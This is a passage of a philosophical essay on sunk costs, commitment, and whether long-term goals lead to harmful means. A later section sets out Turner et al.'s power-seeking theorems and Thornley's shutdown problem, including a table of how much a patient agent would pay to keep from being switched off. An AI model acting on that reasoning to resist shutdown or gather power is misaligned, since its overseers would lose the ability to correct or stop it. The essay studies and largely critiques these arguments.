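*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* is more sceptical. It argues that the convincing real-world examples mostly involve organisations, which probably persist for other reasons, such as competition. It also argues that a bias towards continuing may help individuals learn. Without that bias, a beginner who has paid for a term of cello lessons might stop before she could play anything.

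### Is the effect worse in long projects?

If sunk costs influenced people more the longer a project lasted, that would be a reason to prefer short projects, but the evidence that they do is weak. In another study, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had spent 90 per cent of its $10 million research budget on a plane that radar can't detect, when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last $1 million on finishing the plane. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 would have put $1 million into such a plane. But a project that has used 90 per cent of its budget is also nearly finished, and people may like finishing things. Later experimenters, including Henry Moon (2001), therefore varied spending and completion separately.

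More direct evidence comes from experiments with much shorter waits. Brian Sweis and colleagues (2018) had people wait up to half a minute for entertaining videos, and mice and rats wait for food. The longer they had already waited, the less likely they were to give up, even when the remaining wait was the same. Torben Ott and colleagues (2022) showed that the same pattern can appear among agents that ignore the past, because those still waiting after twenty seconds are, on average, the ones that wanted the reward most. This selection effect also complicates comparisons of long and short projects. A novelist in her ninth year may be less likely to quit than one in her second because the novelists who cared less about their books have already stopped.

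Some evidence also suggests that the effect fades. In the theatre experiment, it had disappeared by the second half of the season. John Gourville and Dilip Soman (1998) found a similar pattern at a health club that billed its members twice a year. Members came most often just after paying and less often as the months passed. Soman (2001) found that people often ignore time they have already spent where they would take account of money. Since the main investment in most long personal goals is time, the theatre experiment may be a poor guide to them. But a mistake of the same size does more damage in a long project, where someone who continues for a bad reason may lose years.

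### Using the past to bind oneself

*Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) describes someone who has paid $400 for a concert ticket, but feels tired on the night and knows he would have a better evening at home. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a tendency to go anyway can be useful. Suppose a woman wants to hear more music but knows she will feel lazy when the evening comes. If she can't bear to waste a ticket, she can buy one in advance to make sure she goes.

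This is a good reason to buy the ticket, given her tendency, but it isn't a reason to go once the evening comes. Doody notes that people can sensibly exploit their own future irrationality, though this doesn't make the irrationality rational. According to Doody, this point was a large part of Steele's criticism of Nozick. In the toxin puzzle, too, a person benefits from being disposed to do something she will have no reason to do when the time comes.

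She can also get the benefit without the tendency. She could give a friend $400 and ask him to return $40 after each of the next ten concerts she attends. On the night of a concert, she would then have $40 to gain by going, which is an ordinary future benefit. Sunk costs also don't seem to keep people to their plans very well. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied gym members who each month paid over $70 and went about 4.3 times. They paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought passes for $10 a visit.

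Nozick's argument works best where the earlier decision was wiser than the later one, as with laziness, and badly where the person has since learned something, such as that the orchestra is terrible. Someone who hates waste can't easily limit the feeling to the right cases. If it gets her to ten concerts worth 20 units each, but also keeps her for an extra year in a degree she ought to leave, which loses her 1,000 units, she is 800 units worse off overall.

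### Making earlier efforts count

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a different defence in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), arguing that people can reasonably care whether past sacrifices lead to anything. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example in which someone prefers that other people's sacrifices for a valuable cause "not be in vain".

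Suppose a man spent twenty years collecting documents for a town history and died before he could write it. His daughter would need 400 hours to finish the book, and for its own sake she would give only 300. But she would give another 150 for her father's work to have produced a book. The book is then worth 450 hours to her, so she should write it. This is consistent with the standard argument, because whether her father collected the documents for nothing still depends on what she does next. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) makes a similar point about people's own pasts. It accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that an investment isn't sunk while a person can still change what it contributes to her life as someone who pursues goals over time. *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (Liu 2024) also considers how people might redeem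 their failures and pointless sacrifices.

Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) objects that Kelly needs to explain which past actions are worth redeeming. The daughter has a reason to complete the work her father spent twenty years on, but if he had spent those years trying to forge banknotes, it would be better for his efforts to be wasted.

Even for a good cause, the reason to redeem past failures can become too strong, because each new failure adds to it. Suppose each attempt at something uses resources worth 50 units and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 100. An attempt is then worth only 0.2 × 100 = 20, so nobody should make one. Now suppose that success would also redeem every earlier failure, adding 10 units for each one. After fifteen failures, success is worth 250 and another attempt is worth 0.2 × 250 = 50, which matches the resources it uses, so the failures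 alone have made it worth trying again. Governments that continue a war so that the dead will not have died in vain reason in much the same way, and every further death strengthens their argument for continuing.

So Kelly's reason is most convincing when success is likely, finishing takes only modest further effort, and the added value has a limit. There may also be easier ways to make past efforts count. The daughter could give her father's documents to the local archive, where another historian could use them.

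### Hiding a mistake

Doody thinks Kelly's account leaves out some ordinary cases. A man might buy a $100 opera ticket only to have the option of going if he feels like it. When he doesn't feel like it, he may still be reluctant to stay at home, although he only ever wanted to go if he was in the mood.

Doody's explanation is that people don't like to reveal what he calls *diachronic misfortune*. A person suffers this when a series of choices leaves her with an outcome she thinks is worse than one she could have had by choosing differently, even if she chose sensibly and was unlucky. If the man stays at home, he is obviously $100 worse off than if he had never bought the ticket. If he goes, other people may think he wanted to go all along, and he may be able to think so himself.

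This explains why people don't honour every sunk cost. In one of Doody's examples, a clerk changing a $1,000 bill accidentally hands over an opera ticket in place of one of the $100 bills. The customer has lost $100, but he doesn't feel that he has to see the opera, because he never chose to buy a ticket. In another, someone rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and the weather is perfect. He doesn't try to get his money's worth by wearing it in the sunshine, since this would only draw attention to his bad luck. Rival explanations, such as a dislike of waste or a habit of sticking to plans, don't easily explain the raincoat case.

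Doody thinks it is reasonable to want to hide such misfortunes. People rely on one another and prefer partners who are predictable and successful, so those who looked successful did better, and humans came to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake. He compares this desire to the taste for sweet things, which probably developed because sugar provides energy. It still isn't unreasonable to enjoy a sweetener that provides none. Doody admits that the evolutionary part of his explanation is speculative.

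One might object that Doody has changed the subject. If opera tickets exploded when unused, everyone would have an excellent reason to go, but this wouldn't show that honouring sunk costs is rational. Doody replies that the explosion has nothing to do with the price of the ticket, whereas having paid for the ticket is what makes staying at home look like a mistake. He also concedes that the textbooks are right about people who mainly want to make money.

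The man loses only an evening by going to the opera. His wish to look consistent could reasonably outweigh that, but it is a poor reason to spend ten more years in a career he dislikes. Doody allows for this, since he says only that the wish counts for something and may be outweighed. A man who has spent years writing a bad novel is a harder case for Doody. People will see that he has failed whether he abandons the novel or publishes it. He can hide the failure only by continuing to write, so on Doody's account he has some reason never to finish. He also has some reason not to look closely at what he has written, which would make it harder for him to write a better novel.

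### How much evidence of failure is enough?

The woman whose project had a 1 per cent monthly risk of ruin did better by dropping ruined projects at once, but she always knew when one was ruined. A novelist with ten rejection letters doesn't know whether her book is bad or she has been unlucky.

Psychologists use the word "grit" for perseverance towards long-term goals. In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that it is partly a matter of belief, because people often stop trying when they lose confidence that they can succeed. Someone pursuing a difficult goal will meet many setbacks, and these are real evidence that she will fail. Morton and Paul think she may still reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before concluding that she will fail.

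An example shows why this could be a good policy. Suppose each publisher rejects 90 per cent of good novels and 99 per cent of poor ones, and a novelist thinks hers is equally likely to be either. After ten rejections, the probability that it is good falls from 50 to about 28 per cent. If the novel is good, she has a 35 per cent chance of abandoning it if her rule is to stop after ten rejections, but only a 12 per cent chance if she waits for twenty. If it is poor, waiting means sending it to nearly twice as many publishers, which matters little if each attempt takes a stamp but a lot if it takes a year.

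She could follow this policy while believing that she will probably fail. But Morton and Paul also defend her confidence that she will succeed, which is more controversial because wanting to succeed isn't evidence that she will. They answer that evidence rarely determines exactly when a person must change her mind. Within the range it leaves open, she can let the importance of persevering influence how much evidence she requires. But she can't ignore the evidence altogether, and she can't raise her standard after every rejection, because then no number of rejections could meet it.

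In the example with exact percentages there is no such range, because anyone who accepts the figures must believe that the novel has a 28 per cent chance of being good. Real novelists have no such figures, so Morton and Paul's view is more plausible for them. The novelist may still be uncomfortable knowing that a sensible friend with the same evidence has concluded that she will fail. Morton and Paul say that much of the grit people show is irrational, and that whether it is rational depends partly on a person's usual circumstances. If early setbacks have often been misleading in the novelist's line of work, she has more reason to discount them.

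Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, describes a similar firmness in people's intentions. In his example, a man doodling in a café for no particular reason will happily stop if his wife suggests leaving. If he then sees a tiresome neighbour come in, and keeps doodling to avoid notice, he will probably ask her to wait, because he now has a reason for doodling that he considers more important than leaving at once. Alonso thinks a commitment combines an intention with this kind of endorsement, and so survives some new reasons to do something else. If the neighbour leaves, the man has no reason to continue, however long he has been doodling. This suggests that a novelist deciding whether to give up can ask whether her reasons for starting the book still apply.

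### Letting go

Other psychologists have studied people who give up goals they can't achieve. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues (2003) asked people how easily they stop working toward an important goal when they have to abandon it, and how easily they find new goals. People who did these things more easily tended to report greater well-being. The participants included parents of children with cancer, many of whom had been forced to abandon plans for reasons they couldn't control.

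In a later meta-analysis, Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath (2020) found that quality of life had a correlation of only about 0.08 with the ability to let go of goals and about 0.19 with the ability to take up new ones. Both are small on a scale from −1 to 1. Letting go was more strongly related to lower distress than to feeling good. These results come mostly from questionnaires, and people who are already happy may find it easier to let go and start again.

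This research is compatible with Morton and Paul's view. Wrosch and his colleagues asked about goals that people *have* to stop pursuing, and the novelist is still trying to find out whether she has to. It may be best to be slow to conclude that a goal is out of reach but quick to move on afterwards. The larger figure for taking up new goals is also a reason not to depend on a single one. A woman who has been writing a novel and learning the cello can turn to the cello if no publisher wants the novel, and having that option may help her judge the novel's prospects more honestly.

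### Does a good life need commitments?

A person could avoid making commitments instead of asking when to abandon them. Cheshire Calhoun argued in *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009) that a good life doesn't require what she called substantive commitments, which "give shape to a life, or define an identity" (quoted in Golden, *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*).

Someone with such a commitment is prepared to keep to it even if she loses interest. Calhoun accepts that this suits many people, but she doesn't think everyone needs it. A woman might teach abroad for six years because she loves it, then build boats for eight, and have close friends throughout. At each stage she works hard and makes plans, but she would leave if she stopped caring about the work. She may have achievements, affection and a sense of who she is without having resolved to continue with anything.

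One could reply, with Mintoff, that people find some goods only by devoting years to them. But this shows only that she will miss some goods, as everyone does. Habit, or a teacher whose company she enjoys, might also get her through the dull months of learning an instrument.

Chang is inclined to agree with Calhoun about commitments that resemble promises. But she suspects, without arguing for it, that the commitments a person makes privately, such as resolving that someone is the one for her, matter more to a good life. Her view is somewhat plausible about love. If the boat-builder's husband knew that she would leave him as soon as she lost interest, he might enjoy her company and still feel that something was missing.

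Other people can need someone's commitment even when she doesn't need it herself. Alonso points out that people keep finding new reasons to change course as circumstances change, so commitments are better than mere intentions for coordinating with others. Two people can't sensibly buy a house or raise a child together if either will reconsider whenever something more attractive turns up. Calhoun's argument is therefore strongest for personal projects such as learning the cello, where nobody else loses much if the person stops.

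Golden takes a position between Calhoun and Frankfurt. He thinks nobody can have integrity without commitments, but that people can be committed to the right things in the wrong way, for example fanatically. He objects to Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness because it treats mixed feelings as a defect. He prefers what he calls humility, in which people expect conflict and loss to change them and learn from both. On this view, a surgeon who sometimes wonders whether she should have been a teacher isn't failing at her commitment.

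### Should people treat their projects as dispensable?

In *Against commitment*, Venkatesh (2022) objects on moral grounds to commitment in a strict sense taken from Bernard Williams. A person is committed to a project in this sense only if she doesn't regard it as *dispensable*, which means that in her normal thinking she won't consider options that involve abandoning it or acting seriously against it.

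Williams's best-known example is George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and turns down a job in a laboratory that develops them. His family needs the money, and whoever takes the job instead will pursue the research more dangerously. Utilitarians, who think people should always do whatever produces the most well-being, would have George treat his opposition as one more thing to weigh. Williams thought that nobody could really be committed to anything on those terms. Venkatesh agrees, but he argues that three less demanding moral principles also require people to treat their projects as dispensable:

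1. People who can save others in their immediate vicinity from serious and urgent danger ought at least to consider doing so. A man on his way to an interview for the job he has always wanted should consider missing it to save a drowning child.
2. People who make use of others for a project should sometimes be prepared to give it up for their sake. Nearly every project makes use of others. A birdwatcher, for instance, needs a coat and binoculars that somebody else made.
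3. People who contribute to unjust social structures share a responsibility to change them. If a fashion writer campaigns against sweatshops, she has to accept that following fashion as she knows it may become impossible.

The drowning child isn't enough to make Venkatesh's case, because Williams allowed that people might abandon their commitments in extreme situations. Venkatesh therefore argues that emergencies are constant. Trade connects people in rich countries with people in danger all over the world, and some philosophers think that donations could save many of them. It is disputed whether donations are that effective, and whether a stranger on another continent is in someone's immediate vicinity because he made her shoes. Venkatesh replies that anyone who accepts the principle should at least look into these claims, and be ready to reconsider her projects if the claims are true.

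The principle about making use of others needs fewer assumptions. A woman could satisfy it even if she were prepared to stop her project only if it would do terrible harm to the people it relies on. But Venkatesh says this readiness must be part of her ordinary outlook, not something only a catastrophe could force on her.

A defender of Williams can reply that to keep asking whether one ought to have one's projects is alienating. Venkatesh grants this, but says that refusing to ask is alienating too, because it cuts a person off from everyone outside the project. He adds that she will then misunderstand the project itself, since it exists only because of what other people have done. He seems right that understanding a project requires recognizing what others contributed to it, but a historian can know how much she owes to archivists and papermakers without often asking whether, for their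 sake, she should stop writing.

Venkatesh says that he isn't arguing against political struggle, close relationships or most of what people call commitment. Ordinary commitments can have conditions, and Bratman's planner could take seriously the option of responding to other people's emergencies. Venkatesh doesn't object to a surgeon who no longer wonders whether she should have studied law, as long as she would consider leaving surgery if other people's lives depended on it.

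## Does devotion to a goal lead to harmful means?

Perplexed's remaining worry was that people with large goals may become megalomaniacs who will use any means to achieve them. A surgeon who would give up surgery to save other people's lives isn't like this, but some people would sacrifice almost anyone to a project.

Devotion to a goal can lead to harmful means in different ways. Suppose a man wants to found a school, and the best site is a field belonging to an old farmer who won't sell. The man may think the school will do enough good to justify cheating the farmer. He may be so absorbed in his plans that he never thinks about what the farmer would lose. Or he may get elected to the town council without thinking about the field, because a seat there would help with almost anything a school might need over thirty years. Once he has the seat, he can force the farmer to sell.

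### When no cost seems too high

In his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper tried to explain how benevolent people come to think violence is reasonable. In his account, they begin with the harmless idea that an action is rational if it is a good means to some end. They infer that nobody can act rationally in politics without first deciding what the ideal society would be like, and they treat everything they do as a step towards it. Popper called this *Utopianism*.

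Popper's objection starts from the fact that science can't settle which ends to pursue. Physics can help someone build a plough but can't show that he ought to want one. People who disagree about the ideal society therefore can't always resolve their differences by argument. Each then has a reason to crush the others, because no one can carry out a plan for the whole of society while rivals are carrying out a different one.

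The length of the project makes this worse. Suppose the planners expect to need fifty years. People's ideas about what is desirable will change in that time, especially since the planners are changing how everyone lives. If the aim changes in year twenty, the work already done may lead away from the new aim. The planners can prevent this only by holding everyone to the original aim with propaganda, censorship and force. Parfit's young nobleman also feared that his ideals would change, but he had to bind only himself.

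Popper advised people to fight concrete evils, such as poverty and disease, rather than work towards a perfect society. People can agree about evils more easily because they can see them and listen to those who suffer from them. He also thought that no generation should have to suffer for the happiness of later ones, since all generations are transient and have an equal right to consideration. He didn't object to ambitious reforms, though, and hoped for an international court and police force.

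In *On the pursuit of the ideal*, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1988) argued that if people could solve all human problems for ever, no sacrifice would seem too great. But he thought they couldn't, because the things people rightly value conflict. A society can't have both complete liberty and complete equality, for example. Philosophy Break quotes him adding that solutions create new problems. Children get the freedom and prosperity their grandparents longed for, and then face difficulties that these have caused. So people suffer for a perfect society that never arrives.

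A planner can reach terrible conclusions without the certainty that Popper and Berlin both blame. Suppose he thinks a policy has one chance in a thousand of making ten billion future people happy. The expected number of happy people is 0.001 × 10 billion = 10 million, so he may think the policy is worth ruining a million lives now.

More doubt would help him if he also considered that the policy might make ten billion future people miserable. If that is as likely as success, the two possibilities cancel out and only the million ruined lives are left. But he may have some reason to think success is slightly more likely than disaster, and with numbers this large, a slight difference is enough to outweigh those lives. Popper also held that people should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness, which would rule out the policy whatever the probabilities.

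### Trotsky and Dewey

Leon Trotsky, one of the leaders of the Russian Revolution, defended the opposite view in his essay *Their Morals and Ours* (1938). According to Price's *Our Morals and Theirs* (2020), he particularly wanted to answer the charge that his and Lenin's methods had led to Stalin's mass murders. John Dewey, who had led the commission that cleared Trotsky of the Stalin government's charges, replied a few months later. Novack (1965) reports that Trotsky wanted to write a rejoinder, but other work prevented him.

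Trotsky held that only an end can justify a means, but that the end needs justifying too. For a Marxist, he said, an end is justified if it increases humanity's power over nature and abolishes people's power over one another. He allowed only means that "really" lead to the liberation of mankind, and he ruled out methods that set workers against each other or made them depend on their leaders. But he did not object to violence as such. He thought a slave who uses it to break his chains is not morally equal to an owner who uses it to chain him.

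Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with much of this. He too thought that only consequences can justify a means, and he rejected any appeal to conscience or eternal truths. But he complained that Trotsky hadn't looked at the consequences. Trotsky had deduced from a supposed law of history that class struggle was the way to liberate mankind, so he saw no need to check what class struggle actually leads to. Dewey compared him to a physician who deduces the only way to health from a law of biology and sees no need to investigate further. There are also several ways to carry on a class struggle, and choosing sensibly between them requires comparing their results.

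Dewey thought that the saying "the end justifies the means" has a bad name because people take the end to be their end-in-view, the outcome they foresee. Suppose a man can found a school by cheating a farmer, and the outcome he foresees is happy pupils. He values the school at 100 units and the farmer's loss at 30, so cheating seems to gain 70. But the neighbours will also hear about it and stop trusting one another in business, a further loss of 40, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a court will close the school. The expected result is then 0.5 × 100 − 30 − 40 = −20.

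Dewey's test would show that many supposedly necessary evils are unjustified. But if the chance of closure is only 10 per cent, the result is 0.9 × 100 − 70 = 20, and the test gives no reason not to cheat the farmer. Someone who still thinks it wrong needs a moral limit that doesn't come from adding up consequences.

### Distance, certainty or a lack of limits?

Popper's argument about the fifty years applies to goals that require other people to cooperate whether they want to or not. A long horizon alone doesn't make people ruthless. A woman who plants an oak wood for her great-grandchildren looks further ahead than most revolutionaries, but she doesn't need anyone else to share her aim. The town historian is in no danger of becoming ruthless either, though the founder of a school might be if he needs the same teachers and parents to support him for decades.

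Certainty isn't always dangerous. Someone who is certain that torture is wrong is less likely to take part in it than someone who is undecided.

A lack of moral limits can lead to harm even without a distant goal or certainty about it. A robber who needs money by Friday may have no long-term goals and serious doubts about his whole way of life. So the lack of limits seems to be the main fault, and distance and certainty make it more dangerous. If a plan needs fifty years, the people carrying it out can hurt others for decades before anyone can show that it has failed, and if they are certain of it, they will explain the failure away.

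The size of a goal also matters for the many people who would break a moral rule if they gained enough by it. Suppose a researcher would fake a result only if she gained more than 50 units of value. She wouldn't do it to save a three-month project worth 10, but she would to save a ten-year project worth 200. If she spent the ten years on forty small projects, she might have more opportunities to cheat, but she would gain too little from each to take it. This is a good reason to be wary of large goals, at least for people who know they would cheat for a large enough gain.

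### When other concerns drop out of mind

A man who ruins the farmer without noticing has made a different mistake. In *On the Psychology of Extremism*, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2021) attribute such behaviour to *motivational imbalance*. People have several basic needs, including safety, affection and respect, and each normally limits how they satisfy the others. A man who wants respect doesn't usually risk his life for it, because he also wants to live. When one need becomes much stronger than the rest, people pay less attention to their other needs and begin to consider actions that those needs would have ruled out. The paper applies this idea to crash diets and dangerous sports as well as to political violence, so extreme behaviour in this sense need not hurt anybody else.

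James Shah, Ron Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) had earlier found evidence of the process in *Forgetting All Else*. They asked people about their own goals, then briefly flashed words on a screen and measured how fast people responded to other words. After seeing a word for a goal they were committed to, people responded more slowly to words for their other goals, and the more committed they were, the more they slowed down. Shah and his colleagues called this *goal shielding*. Goal shielding also helped people make progress, which is presumably why it exists.

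*The Multifinality Constraints Effect*, by Catalina Köpetz and colleagues (2011), is probably the best test of the claim about limits. They found that people with other goals in mind accept fewer ways of achieving their current goal, and that this restriction weakens as the current goal becomes more important. For example, a man choosing his lunch will reject some dishes if he is thinking about his weight, but fewer of them if he is very hungry. This fits the theory well, but people may hold on to their moral concerns more firmly than their diets, so the finding may not extend to acts like cheating a farmer.

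Blanka Rip, Robert Vallerand and Marc-André Lafrenière (2012) studied harmful means more directly in *Passion for a Cause, Passion for a Creed*. They surveyed supporters of Quebec independence and devout Muslims. People with an *obsessive* passion, which they felt unable to control and which conflicted with the rest of their lives, were more inclined to support extreme methods. People with a *harmonious* passion, which fitted in with their other concerns, tended to prefer peaceful ones. Both groups cared deeply about the cause. The study can't show that obsession causes extremism, since people who already favor extreme methods may become obsessive. But it is some evidence that a person can be devoted to one thing for life without neglecting everything else.

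Other concerns can also drop out of mind when a goal is modest and short-term. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 theology students to walk to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who thought they had plenty of time, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late, though the sample was small.

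### Missing a target by a little

Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) tested whether goals make people dishonest in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. Students made words out of sets of letters over several short rounds. Some had to reach a target number of words, with or without a cash reward, and others only had to do their best. The students marked their own work and believed nobody could check it, but the researchers could match each claim to the words the student had made.

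Students who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than students who were asked only to do their best, even when reaching the target earned no money. Students who narrowly missed were especially likely to overstate. One explanation is that someone who needs nine words and has eight only has to lie about one, while someone with four has to lie about five.

Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman (2009) used this experiment and others in *Goals Gone Wild* to argue that managers set too many targets. They said specific, difficult targets make people neglect whatever the targets leave out, take bigger risks and cheat. One of their examples was the American retailer Sears, which in the early 1990s told its car mechanics to bring in $147 an hour. Mechanics across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs.

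Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the theory that specific, difficult goals improve performance, replied in the same issue of the journal. They accused *Goals Gone Wild* of relying on anecdotes and misreporting research, and cited hundreds of studies in which such goals had helped. They also said they had written about the pitfalls themselves, and that the remedy was to set better goals and supervise people properly.

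The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because targets can both make people work harder and make some of them cheat. Locke and Latham are right that the Sears story can't show how the mechanics would have behaved without a target. The experiment with the words avoids this problem because it had a comparison group, but it can't show how often targets do more harm than good at work, where somebody usually checks the results.

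None of this counts against long-term goals in particular, because the students' goals lasted only minutes. If people are most tempted to cheat when they are just short of a target, someone who does forty three-month projects in ten years may face that temptation forty times, while someone with one ten-year project may face it only once, though with more to lose. A goal such as being a good teacher has no set target to fall just short of.

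### Why patience makes power useful

The founder who joined the council only had to look ahead and notice that influence would be useful. He didn't have to think that his school justified any harm, or forget about the farmer. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves that something similar holds for a wide range of goals. Its results concern artificial agents that always choose the best way to achieve their goal.

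A small decision tree illustrates the idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads through a hall to one room, and the right path leads through a similar hall to a choice of two rooms. The agent stays forever in the room it enters. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so suppose that each hall and room has a random value to it between 0 and 1.

If the agent has no patience, it considers only the halls and is equally likely to go left or right. If it is extremely patient, time in a hall hardly matters compared with time in a room. Two of the three rooms are on the right, so the best room is there two times out of three, and the agent goes right with a probability of 2/3. With nine rooms on the right and one on the left, the probability would be 9/10.

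Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as roughly the average, over many possible goals, of the best value it could achieve from there. The single room on the left is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the two on the right is worth 2/3, so the agent has more power on the right. This result doesn't depend much on the values being random. If the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the room worth 3 is on the right in four of the six possible orders. Now suppose that somebody will switch the agent off if it enters the room on the left. Most of the goals it could have then give it a reason to avoid being switched off, even though none of them is about survival.

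The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, considered an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its off button. Thornley's assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, are mostly standard principles of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Thornley proved from these assumptions that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects to happen after somebody presses the button, it will try to get somebody to press it.

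Thornley also proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit at every future step while it is running and nothing once it is off. If γ again sets how far ahead the agent looks, running for ever is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). If the agent can reduce the chance of being switched off at the next step from 50 to 10 per cent, and cannot be switched off after that, doing so is worth 0.4 times this amount.

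| Patience (γ) | Value of running for ever | Most it would pay to protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 39.6 |

The same reasoning applies to people. A head teacher who cares only about this term loses little if the governors dismiss her. If she has a thirty-year plan for the school, she loses nearly everything she was working for, so she has more reason to hide bad exam results from the governors. Here, unlike in Popper's argument, the long horizon itself adds to her reason to deceive. It would do so even if she were modest about her plan and had many other interests, though her modesty and those interests might stop her from acting on it.

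### How much power, and at what cost?

These theorems fall far short of showing that agents with distant goals will harm others to achieve them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Some goals also give an agent no reason to gather resources. If an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire money or technology would delay it.

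Gallow finds that a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. The biases can conflict, since an action that opens up more options may leave more to chance. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

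Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim about power has more truth in it than Gallow allows. In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two positions, one of which offers every option the other does and at least one more. If the agent's goals are random, it will more likely than not choose the position with more options. If the extra options would let it do better whatever its goals are, it is practically certain to choose that position and will even run some risk to get there. Tarsney thinks money and energy are roughly like this.

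Real choices are seldom so simple, because people usually gain some options by giving up others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent is more likely to choose.

An example with four possible outcomes illustrates his proof. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Suppose the agent is easy to please, and values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It expects a value of 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it favours a good one, so it prefers the first position. If it is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, it expects 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second, so it prefers the second. Which position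 gives the agent more power therefore depends on what it wants.

This problem mostly disappears for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, enough to bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Such power would attract agents with almost any goals, unless they were already doing very well or the attempt would require them to give up too much. But in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power, seeking power is risky and takes time away from other things, such as a quiet private life. Most people with long-term goals are in this position, including the town historian, who would gain very little by becoming prime minister.

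Having power in this sense also doesn't require taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any of the others suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People who want different things and won't defer to one another do have to compete for power, and Tarsney leaves open when it would be useful to take it away from others.

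Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even this leaves out the most important step. Those who worry that artificial agents will disempower humanity have to show that these agents would pursue power no matter how much it harmed others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

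He has two more technical objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One concerns how they count options. Suppose someone adds a place called Dreamland to the tree above. It has seven rooms where the agent does nothing but count sheep, and once there the agent can never return to the fork. The best of the ten rooms is now in Dreamland seven times out of ten, so a patient agent will probably go there. If this is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because one room for counting sheep is much like another, then the number of rooms isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and it can't show that they will avoid being switched off.

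The other objection is that what an agent would do with different values may tell us little about what it will do with its actual values. Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. But a decent man isn't close to becoming a criminal just because there are more kinds of crime than kinds of help. The theorems don't cover how he came to have his values, which is what matters.

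This reply is convincing about decent people and about any agent whose designers have given it decent values. It is less reassuring when nobody knows what an agent values, which is the case Tarsney has in mind, though he doesn't claim that future agents will have random goals. An agent can also do harm without wanting power over all of humanity, as the head teacher could by deceiving a few governors.

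### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to accept moral limits on how one pursues a goal. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called these *side constraints* and distinguished them from weighing harm against benefits. If the founder gives the farmer's loss a weight of 50, he will cheat the farmer to build a school worth 60. With a side constraint against fraud, he won't cheat him even for a school worth 6,000, though he can still devote his whole life to the school.

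The founder will sometimes have to accept a worse result. Suppose a property developer will cheat five farmers unless the founder cheats one. A side constraint against cheating still forbids him to cheat, although there would be less cheating if he did. Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), thought this hard to justify. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to a catastrophe. If they don't, they may fail to restrain the people Popper was most worried about, who often believe their plans will prevent a catastrophe.

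Side constraints also limit the scope of Thornley's theorem, which assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption. A head teacher who thinks it wrong to deceive her governors doesn't satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't imply that she will deceive them, however patient she is.

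Another remedy is to have several goals that compete for attention. This follows from Kruglanski's theory, and Berlin would also have approved of weighing values against one another. If the founder has friends, a family and a place in the village band, he has more reasons to notice that he is about to do something terrible. However, he will probably achieve less, since goal shielding helps people make progress. Having many goals also doesn't make someone good, since a man can cheat a farmer for the sake of his school, his family and his reputation.

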